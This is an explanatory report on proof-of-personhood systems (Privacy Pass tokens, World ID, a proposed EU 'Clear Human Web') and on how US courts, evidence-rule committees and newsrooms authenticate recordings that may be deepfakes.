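When a browser first asks for a page, the site replies with a challenge that lists the issuers it trusts. The browser picks a long random number, blinds it and sends it to one of those issuers. The issuer runs whatever check it uses, signs the blinded number and sends the result back. The browser removes the blinding and asks for the page again, this time attaching the number and its signature as a token. The site verifies the signature with the issuer's public key, without contacting the issuer, and keeps a list of used numbers so that nobody can use a token there twice. The issuer saw only the blinded number and the site sees the unblinded one, so they can't link the two even if they share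 their records.

An issuer and a site could still link a token to a person by comparing times. If the issuer signed one token at 9:14:05 and the site received one at 9:14:06, the two probably belong to the same person. Browsers can make this harder by collecting tokens in advance. A dishonest issuer could also sign each customer's tokens with a different key, so that the key needed to verify a token would reveal the customer. Browsers can prevent this by accepting only a key that the issuer has published for everyone.

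A blind token does less than a personhood credential. It has no nullifier, so a site can't recognise a returning visitor or keep a banned one out. It also proves only what its issuer checked. Apple's issuers confirm that a device is genuine and others confirm that a puzzle was solved, but according to Porcelli no Privacy Pass issuer yet confirms that the user is a person.

### World ID

World, formerly Worldcoin, has enrolled more people in proof of personhood than anyone else. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, co-founded it, and the company Tools for Humanity developed it. *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes Before Your Next* (Torpey, 2026) describes the enrolment device, the Orb, as a sphere that photographs a person's face and irises.

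Software turns the iris picture into an *iris code*, a string of digits that is nearly the same each time the same eye is scanned. World compares the new code with those of everyone already enrolled. If nothing matches, the person's phone receives a World ID. The phone can then use a zero-knowledge proof and a nullifier to show a website that the visitor is a distinct human without revealing which one. A redesign in April 2026 added account recovery and single-use nullifiers, according to *World launches upgraded ID for apps, AI & business* (Salmon, 2026).

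The proof itself can be very private. Checking for duplicates is harder to keep private, because World can spot someone enrolling twice only if it keeps something from the first visit. The Bavarian Data Protection Authority (2025), which supervises World in the EU, found that World kept the codes unencrypted in a database from July 2023 to May 2024. Since then World has split each code into shares held by different organisations, which compare codes jointly without any of them holding a whole one. If a code were the single digit 7, one organisation might hold 9 and another 8. These add up to 17, and only the last digit counts, so neither organisation could work out the code from its own share.

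This protects people as long as the organisations don't combine their shares. During the Bavarian investigation, one of these organisations was a subsidiary of the foundation that runs World, and the foundation pointed to a contract that set a penalty for combining shares. Such a contract is a weaker safeguard between a foundation and its subsidiary than between independent organisations.

By World's own count, about 18 million people have enrolled, three times as many as in July 2024 but only about 0.2 percent of the world's population. They have used their credentials 150 million times, or about eight times each, according to Biometric Update's *World ID makes case for enterprise scale authentication*. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reports that World has struggled to persuade ordinary internet users to sign up. World opened a phone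 app in more than 150 countries in October, but the main obstacle remains because World's strongest proof still requires a visit to an iris-scanning Orb, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026).

World has therefore turned to companies. In April it announced work with DocuSign, Zoom and Okta, which manages logins for businesses (Biometric Update, *World targets central IDV, AI agent management role with selfie biometrics*). In October it launched banking tools that combine liveness checks, credentials and checks on AI agents (Singal, 2026, *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*). Torpey notes that World named no bank as a customer.

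World's Zoom product shows what companies want from proof of personhood. It compares the Orb's picture of the user with a fresh selfie and frames from the video call. If all three match, a "Human" badge appears beside the user's face. World advertises the product with the story of Arup's fake video call, and offers to put an Orb in the client's office so that staff can enrol there.

The badge might well have prevented the fraud at Arup, because the fake colleagues would not have had one. But it lasts for 24 hours by default, and employers can extend that to 30 days. Unless the software checks again, someone could pass with his own face and switch to a false one later in the day. In an office meeting, everybody already knows the names, so the pseudonyms that make World ID private don't hide who anyone is. An employee whose boss installs an Orb may find it awkward to refuse to use it, although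 no law obliges her to.

World supports the claim that AI drives verification less well than its advertising suggests. The project started with a new cryptocurrency that it gave to people who let it scan their eyes. It now talks less about the coin, which has lost about 95 percent of its peak value, and more about bots. Two of the first firms to test the Zoom badge, Bain Capital and Pantera Capital, have invested in the coin, in Bain's case through its crypto arm, so their interest says little about demand from other companies. Altman is on both sides of the problem, because OpenAI also makes software that generates realistic video. (Adler and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI, thank an employee of Tools for Humanity for his contributions but say they endorse no particular system.)

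### What the regulators objected to

Regulators and courts in several countries have acted against World, for three main reasons.

Kenya's High Court ordered Worldcoin companies in May 2025 to delete the biometric data they had collected there, because they had obtained consent by offering people cryptocurrency. The Philippine privacy commission reached a similar conclusion that October. BusinessWorld's *Tools for Humanity asked to stop operations* lists its grounds as undue influence over consent, poor information, excessive collection and a risk of irreparable harm. Tools for Humanity replied that it had spent a year on compliance and that the order could deny millions of Filipinos protection from AI-driven fraud, according to Daily Tribune's *Tech firm to appeal NPC privacy order* (2025). That may be true, but it doesn't address the problem with payment, which is that someone who needs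 the money is poorly placed to weigh the consequences of a lifelong biometric record.

World scanned 8,302 people in Hong Kong before the privacy commissioner told it to stop in May 2024 (Hong Kong Free Press, *Hong Kong orders crypto project Worldcoin to halt operations in city*, 2024). The commissioner thought World had no need to collect face and iris images.

The Bavarian authority reprimanded World for storing the codes unprotected and ordered it to delete the codes and shares it had collected in its European operation up to 13 December 2024. World must also obtain explicit consent from new users and let people have their data erased. Each failure to carry out one of the main orders would cost it €50,000. The deadlines start only when the decision becomes final.

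In that case, World argued that iris codes are not personal data because nobody attaches a name to them, and compared its work with using biometrics to guard the entrance to a secure building. It also said that letting people erase their codes on request would defeat the purpose. This part of the argument is logically sound, since someone who erased his code could return the next day as a new person. Every system of this kind faces the same difficulty, because an issuer can't recognize returning people if it has deleted its record of them.

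Short-lived credentials would reduce the conflict. If everyone had to enrol again each January, the issuer could delete the whole list each December, and erasure requests would wait a year at most. But people would have to visit an Orb every year, and those who were reluctant to go once might not keep going.

Colombia has gone furthest. In October 2025 its regulator ordered World's data operations there to close, and on 18 June 2026 it rejected the companies' appeal, according to Marcasur's *Colombia Confirms Definitive Closure of World Foundation*. Moss (2026), in *Colombia Confirms the Permanent Shutdown of Worldcoin's Iris-Scanning Operation*, reports that the regulator considers the ruling binding on any foreign firm that processes Colombians' data. Spain's regulator only issued a warning, in February 2026, days before World planned to reopen in Barcelona. It told Tools for Humanity that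 the scans might break EU law, but did not fine it or find a violation, according to PPC Land's *Spain's data regulator warns World's iris scan operator over GDPR risks*.

### The Clear Human Web

An issuer that already knows who its people are, as EU governments do, could avoid most of those objections, none of which is to proving personhood itself. Porcelli, an independent researcher, proposes using the EU digital wallet's personal data set, which must be unique to each person within a country, to create a *Clear Human Web*, a group of websites open only to visitors whom a person vouches for.

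A reader's wallet would prove to one registered issuer that she holds the data set, without showing her name or anything else in it. It would also give the issuer a pseudonym, so the issuer could count the tokens she had received. The issuer would then blind-sign *k* Privacy Pass tokens, which would last until it changed its key, a period Porcelli calls an *epoch*. The reader's browser would spend one token to open a session at each site. Only the issuer would have to register under the EU's wallet rules, and the sites would need no new technical standard.

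He tests the design's five goals against seven adversaries: a curious site, sites that pool their records, a site that colludes with an issuer, the state, people who rent out their tokens, a program acting for someone, and a network observer.

| Goal | What it means | Main weakness today |
|---|---|---|
| Admission by persons | Someone with an EU identity data set stands behind every visit and every site | An issuer could sign tokens without checking anybody |
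| No identity | Nobody learns from the system who reads what or who publishes which site | A state that runs an issuer learns who enrols; a network observer sees addresses |
| Unlinkability | Nobody can connect two visits by one person | Network addresses can connect them |
| Bounded multiplicity | One person can be at most *k* visitors to a site in an epoch | A person can create several pseudonyms |
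| Tolerance of delegation | A person may let a program use her tokens | A site can't tell delegation from renting |

The state is the most important adversary for someone reading forbidden news. If it ran the issuer, it could see how often she collected tokens but not where she used them. It could also cancel her identity data. Her remaining tokens would work until the epoch ended, and then she would be shut out. A longer epoch would give her more time to object, but also give a thief more time to use stolen tokens.

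An issuer that colluded with a website still could not match a token to a pseudonym, except by timing. But it could let large numbers of machines onto the site by giving them tokens. The only remedy would be to remove that issuer from the list of trusted issuers, and nobody has decided who would keep the list.

Stored tokens aren't tied to one site, so a dishonest site could take a visitor's token and use it elsewhere before she does. Tokens made for a single site would prevent this, but the issuer would then know when each first visit happens.

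The number of visitors that one person can pretend to be on a site is at most the sum of the token limits of all the issuers the site accepts. Each visit can fetch only as many pages as the site allows. If a site accepts one issuer that gives each person 100 tokens a week, and allows ten pages a minute in two-hour sessions, one person's program could fetch 100 × 10 × 120 = 120,000 pages a week. Such limits would curb the largest crawlers, but a company that borrowed a few hundred people's tokens could still copy a large site.

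The limit doesn't yet hold even in that loose form, because wallets let users delete one pseudonym and make another, and each new one gets another *k* tokens. Fixing this would take a pseudonym that the wallet ties to the person, which EU planners regard as necessary in the long run but have not built. In Porcelli's ideal version, the wallet would produce one pseudonym per person for each site, without an issuer. The site could then ban a visitor for the rest of the epoch without learning who she was. That would require zero-knowledge proofs that reveal no facts at all and can create such pseudonyms, and the published ones do neither. Even the simple version can't be used until the wallets are available, and nobody has run it with real users.

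### Sellers, agents and people left out

Some people will sell their proof of personhood. Porcelli cites research on Idena, an earlier network that verified people with tests they all took at the same time. Organisers paid some participants for access to their keys, and 23 entities, including some of these organisers, controlled about 40 percent of the accounts by May 2022. He also cites a study of a marketplace where AI agents hire people for jobs that include getting round login checks, at a median of $25. At that price, 1,000 accounts on one forum would cost $25,000, which is too much for most spammers but not for a government trying to sway an election.

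World and the Clear Human Web deal differently with people who sell their proof of personhood. World can ask for a selfie that matches the Orb's picture, which is kept on the user's phone, so a buyer who is handed the phone can't use it for long. The seller could still take the selfie whenever the buyer asked. The Clear Human Web only limits how much each person has to sell, and its blind signatures protect sellers along with everyone else. Porcelli points to two ideas for making sales riskier: revealing the identity of anyone who uses too many tokens in one place, and letting a buyer steal the seller's secret. Neither is part of any standard.

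A website cannot distinguish a credential that has been sold from one lent to an AI assistant. World now encourages lending. Its AgentKit software lets an agent carry proof that a verified human backs it, as The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing* reports. Adler and colleagues like the idea because a site could suspend the human if the agent cheated. This works only with a nullifier. The present version of the Clear Human Web lacks one, so if a site ended the agent's session, the agent would open another with its owner's next token.

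They also expect people to verify their agents even where nobody requires it, since an agent without a credential would look suspicious. Chesney and Citron feared that this kind of "unraveling" would push people into life logs, but here it counts as an advantage. In both cases, the same pressure would fall on people who had a good reason to stay unverified.

Many people could not verify themselves. Adler and colleagues put the number of people without any official identity document at about 850 million, and 3.3 billion lack an official digital identity for online transactions. The Clear Human Web would exclude people from outside the EU and residents without a suitable phone. World has an advantage here because it scans eyes, so a refugee would not need papers. She would need an Orb nearby, however, and some governments have shut them down. Adler and colleagues suggest keeping the basic service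 open to everybody and using credentials only for extras, but this stops helping once the extras are what people want.

Both designs make each person dependent on one institution, which is a problem. Under World ID, a single private operator decides who counts as a person, and the method for turning irises into codes was secret when the Bavarian authority investigated. The Clear Human Web could have several token issuers, but each reader's identity data would still come from one government. Porcelli adds that if issuers were national, every token would reveal its holder's country.

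### Vouching for a page

Porcelli extends his system to publishers. A site's owner would have an issuer blind-sign the site's web address, and browsers would show readers a badge, much as they now mark secure connections. The owner could stay anonymous, and readers would know that a person was behind the site.

That person may not have written any of the site's content. The badge shows only that someone with an EU identity vouched for the address during that epoch, just as a token shows only that someone vouched for a visitor's session. An owner could fill the site with AI-written articles or lies and keep the badge, as Porcelli acknowledges. A credential limits how many people one liar can pretend to be, which would have helped in the 2017 consultation, but it doesn't stop him from lying as one person.

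A credential could also make a single lie more believable. Adler and colleagues worry that readers will more easily dismiss posts from people without credentials, even when the posts are authentic. Readers could then believe a liar with a credential over a witness who has real footage but no credential.

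## How courts and newsrooms handle possible fakes

Courts and newsrooms depend on authentic recordings, and both dealt with forgeries long before AI. They look for someone accountable to vouch for a particular recording, without checking everyone else. An American court, for example, can hear a witness who has real footage but no credential.

### Getting a recording before a jury

Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the side offering a recording needs enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the recording is what that side claims. If the side has that evidence, the jury sees the recording and decides whether it is genuine, even if the judge isn't convinced.

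If the man whom the officer struck at the protest sues the city, the woman who filmed the blow can testify that the clip is hers and unaltered. A bystander can instead testify that it shows what he saw, which may let her stay out of court. Circumstances can also help, such as the clip being on a phone among other videos from that afternoon. Under Rule 902, a written certificate can replace a witness for business records and the output of some computer processes. The judge who chairs the federal committee on these rules points out that such a certificate doesn't show that the output is reliable (Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*).

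A court can do all this without a signed file or a national identity system, but it does need a named person who can be cross-examined and imprisoned for lying.

### Fakes and false alarms

That threat of prison was slow to take effect in a federal case in Texas. A confidential informant gave the government fabricated recordings of something that never happened, and prosecutors obtained an indictment against another person. They later had the case dismissed without giving a reason on the docket. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the truth came out in open court only when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Nothing in the public record suggests that a forensic examination caught the fabrication, and nobody has established that the informant used generative AI.

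Judges have reached different answers when a party alleges a deepfake. A New York appeals court excluded a video because of such an allegation, and a dissenting judge objected that the majority was making parties prove every recording genuine. In Virginia, a federal court admitted a video on a witness's word although the other side had made a credible case that it was fake. In a third case, a defendant said that a video of him committing a sexual assault was a deepfake, and the court let the jury decide how much weight to give it.

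Courts are better protected against the liar's dividend than voters are, because a lawyer needs some basis for calling evidence fake and a politician on television does not. In 2019 an appeals court upheld a judge's refusal to let the defence show jurors how easily anyone can fake a text message, since nothing connected the demonstration to the messages in the case. In 2021 a federal court in New York reversed a judgment for the defendant after the defence lawyer called the plaintiff's videos "manufactured" without any evidence.

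### A rule kept in reserve

Since 2023 Furman's committee has been considering a special rule for alleged deepfakes, Rule 901(c). Under the working draft, the party challenging a recording must first present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that the recording was fabricated with generative AI. The party offering it must then convince the judge that it is more likely than not authentic.

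The second step matters because a witness who recognises a voice adds little if the voice may be a clone. Suppose the challenger's evidence leads the judge to put the chance that a recorded phone call is real at 40 percent, or odds of 0.67 to 1. A friend of the speaker then says she recognises the voice. If she would say so of 95 percent of real recordings and 80 percent of good clones, her evidence multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.80, or 1.19, which raises the chance to only 44 percent.

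Next, the phone company's records show a call of the right length at the right minute. If such records would exist for 90 percent of real recordings and 10 percent of fakes, they multiply the odds that the recording is real by nine, which raises the chance to about 88 percent. Under the present rule, the friend's testimony alone would normally be enough for the jury to hear the recording.

Elizabeth Shapiro, who represents the Justice Department on the committee, asked how anyone could make the initial showing if deepfakes are undetectable. Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts the committee's proposals, agreed this was difficult but pointed to other clues, such as the device a file came from. (OpenAI has also warned that courts may have no reliable way to spot deepfakes, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026).) Furman suspected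 the showing might be too easy to make, since a defendant could swear that he wasn't the person in the video. Capra answered that a judge would still have to find the statement sufficient.

If Furman is right, the draft would disadvantage people who film anonymously. The officer could swear he never struck the man, and the bystander's word would then ordinarily not be enough. The man's lawyer would want the original phone and the woman who owns it. A stricter test for recordings can therefore increase the pressure to identify the people who make them.

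On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to publish the draft for public comment, mainly because few courts had faced the problem. The Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, had surveyed all federal trial judges. About 45 percent replied, and only 15 of those 931 judges had dealt with a deepfake challenge. Of the others, 82 percent said they would already want some initial evidence before hearing a claim that evidence was a deepfake, but a narrow majority still wanted the rules amended.

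The survey is good evidence that parties seldom allege deepfakes in federal court, but it doesn't count fakes that nobody challenges, so it is much weaker evidence of how many get through. Furman also expects the problem to appear first in state courts, for example in family cases.

Several members thought existing rules were adequate, arguing that forgeries have always been hard to detect and that presenting one is a crime. Shapiro feared that a special rule would encourage deepfake claims, delay trials and force the government to hire experts routinely. Furman countered that deepfakes are unusually easy to make and hard to detect, and that juries find it difficult to disregard a recording of a defendant doing something. Rule-making is also slow. Even if the committee had published the draft last summer, the rule could not have taken effect before December 2028.

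The committee decided to refine the text of a deepfake evidence rule and hold it until judges need it, much as it had in 2025, according to UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)*. It also scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether any rule is necessary (LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*). Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Ontario is moving faster. Its Civil Rules Committee has been drafting rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes and expected to have the text in November, according to Wilbur's *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (2026).

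### When a machine is the witness

A second American proposal, Rule 707, covers evidence that everyone agrees a machine produced, such as a facial recognition match. If a human expert gave the same opinion, the court would test whether the expert's method was reliable. A party can sometimes avoid that test by presenting the machine's output through a witness who only operated the machine. Rule 707 would apply the same test to the output.

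The committee received 59 written comments on the published version of its rule. Three supported it without reservation, 27 wanted changes and 27 opposed it. Many people thought "machine-generated" covered too much, so the committee narrowed the rule to artificial intelligence and added that a party would ordinarily need an expert to explain the system. It didn't send the new version out for comment. In June the committee above it agreed to more study, according to the law firm Proskauer, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put any version more than three years away.

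Rule 707 matters for deepfakes because a detector's score is also machine-generated opinion. A party who wanted to tell jurors that software rated a video "97 percent likely to be AI" would ordinarily need a witness who could explain how the software works and how often it errs. The American Civil Liberties Union told the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) that it wants an expert in every case, because a tool's manufacturer has "every incentive to overstate the tool's accuracy". The same memo lists expense as the first concern about such a requirement, and a city can probably afford an expert more easily than a man suing over a blow to the head.

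### Checking a stranger's video

Newsrooms can't put their sources under oath, and they have far less time than courts. Hoffmann, Arcidiacono and colleagues (2025), in the European Broadcasting Union report *Content provenance and authentication for trusted content with C2PA*, describe two approaches that work best together. Journalists can examine material from strangers for signs of manipulation, and trusted publishers can certify their own.

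If the woman sends her protest clip to a newspaper and asks it not to name her, an editor on the verification desk starts with the source. He asks for the original file and for what she filmed just before and after. Someone who copied the clip from social media usually can't supply either. The editor needs to be satisfied that she was there, and he can often confirm that without seeing her passport.

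He also searches for earlier copies, because putting a false caption on a genuine clip from another year is simpler than making a deepfake. Hoffmann and colleagues discuss tools that help with this, including a database of known fakes and a tool that picks out and sharpens useful frames.

To confirm the location, the editor compares shopfronts, road markings and rooflines with satellite and street-level pictures. Shadows help establish the time. If a signpost 3 metres high casts a 4-metre shadow on level ground, the sun's elevation is arctan(3/4), or about 37 degrees. At the March equinox in Frankfurt, about 50 degrees north, the sun is that high roughly 84 minutes before and after solar noon. The shadow's direction shows which of the two times is right, since morning shadows there fall to the north-west and afternoon ones to the north-east. If the woman says she filmed at dusk, her account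 doesn't match the shadow.

The strongest check is usually other footage of the same moment. If a shopkeeper's security camera and a tourist's phone show the officer's arm coming down, as the original video does, a forger would have had to fake all three from different angles. But one person can now generate a matching set, so the editor has to establish that the cameras belonged to unconnected people.

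A careful forger might pass one of these checks but would have to pass them all. The newspaper keeps the woman's identity private, and nobody else at the protest has to prove anything.

### The publisher signs

An editor can then remove the phone's record from the clip, along with any details that could expose the woman, and sign the published version with the newspaper's certificate. Readers cannot inspect the phone's signature, so they rely on the newspaper to have checked the clip.

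Paquin describes a similar case, in which a news organisation wants to publish a confidential source's signed video and let readers check that it is authentic, without revealing the source or the device. He considers cryptographic proofs that would allow this. The organisation could instead sign the video itself. That is less elegant, and it leaves a secret in the newsroom that a court could demand or a hacker could steal, but it already works under the present standard.

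A signature in a newspaper's name is useful only if impostors can't get one. IPTC keeps a list of verified news publishers to prevent this. After a publisher applies, IPTC manages the identity check, and an established certificate company issues the certificate. IPTC then adds the certificate to a public file that checking tools can load.

The programme began its first phase in 2024 with the BBC and CBC/Radio-Canada. IPTC has since added six more: the German broadcasters WDR and Deutsche Welle, the news agencies AFP and NTB, France Télévisions and Ireland's RTÉ. Others are obtaining certificates. Eight publishers is few for a list intended for the world's press, and all are based in Europe or Canada, although AFP and Deutsche Welle report from almost everywhere.

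The list also depends on software makers. IPTC's *Certificate lists for the Verified News Publishers programme* offers an online checker and examples of signed pictures, but IPTC is still working with the makers of other tools to get the certificates widely accepted. Publishers' signatures also have the same weaknesses as other signed files, including that some platforms strip the record.

IPTC vouches only for the publisher's identity. *Media Provenance* makes clear that IPTC does not claim the content is true or judge the publisher's editorial position, so it does not have to decide which newspapers are honest. But a government's propaganda channel could seek the same kind of certificate as an independent broadcaster, and its signature would be equally valid.

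### What it costs

Checking videos by hand takes skilled people. If six editors each need 40 minutes per clip, they can check 72 in an eight-hour shift. That is plenty for a newspaper, which publishes only a few strangers' videos a day, but far too few for a platform that receives millions. Software can find matching frames and suggest locations, which should shorten each check, but the editor still has to judge whether the source is telling the truth.

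Small newspapers can't afford a desk like this, so they depend on agencies such as AFP. One check then serves many publishers, but a mistake reaches just as many. In court, each party pays for its own expert, so the side with less money may have to leave a fake unchallenged or give up on a genuine video that the other side has challenged.

Both institutions also need people to trust them. The German newspaper whose readers took the AI picture quiz kept more subscribers because those readers already valued it. Someone who thinks every newspaper lies has no reason to care which one signed a video, and may believe an anonymous account instead.

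### Where it fails

Forty minutes of checking is a long time for a newspaper during a riot or on the eve of an election. A faked recording of a candidate can reach most voters before an editor has found the street it supposedly came from, and the correction may never reach them. Checking also delays real footage that people may need, for example to learn which roads are on fire. Signing had not solved this for live coverage as of July 2025, when Hoffmann and colleagues wrote that specifications for live streams were still in progress. A court judgment that comes months or years later can compensate a candidate for a lie but can't rerun the count.

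Relying on witnesses and editors to authenticate video works worst where the state controls the courts and the press. There, a woman who testifies against a police officer gives her name to the people she is accusing. Local editors may lose their jobs for publishing her video, even if they have checked it thoroughly, and the state broadcaster does not want to check it.

She can still send the clip to a foreign newsroom, which can compare it with satellite pictures, look for other footage and publish it under its own signature, without her name. This is probably her best protection, but it works only if she can reach the newsroom safely and the newsroom is interested. Her government can also block the foreign site and call the video a deepfake, and no independent court at home can make it prove that.
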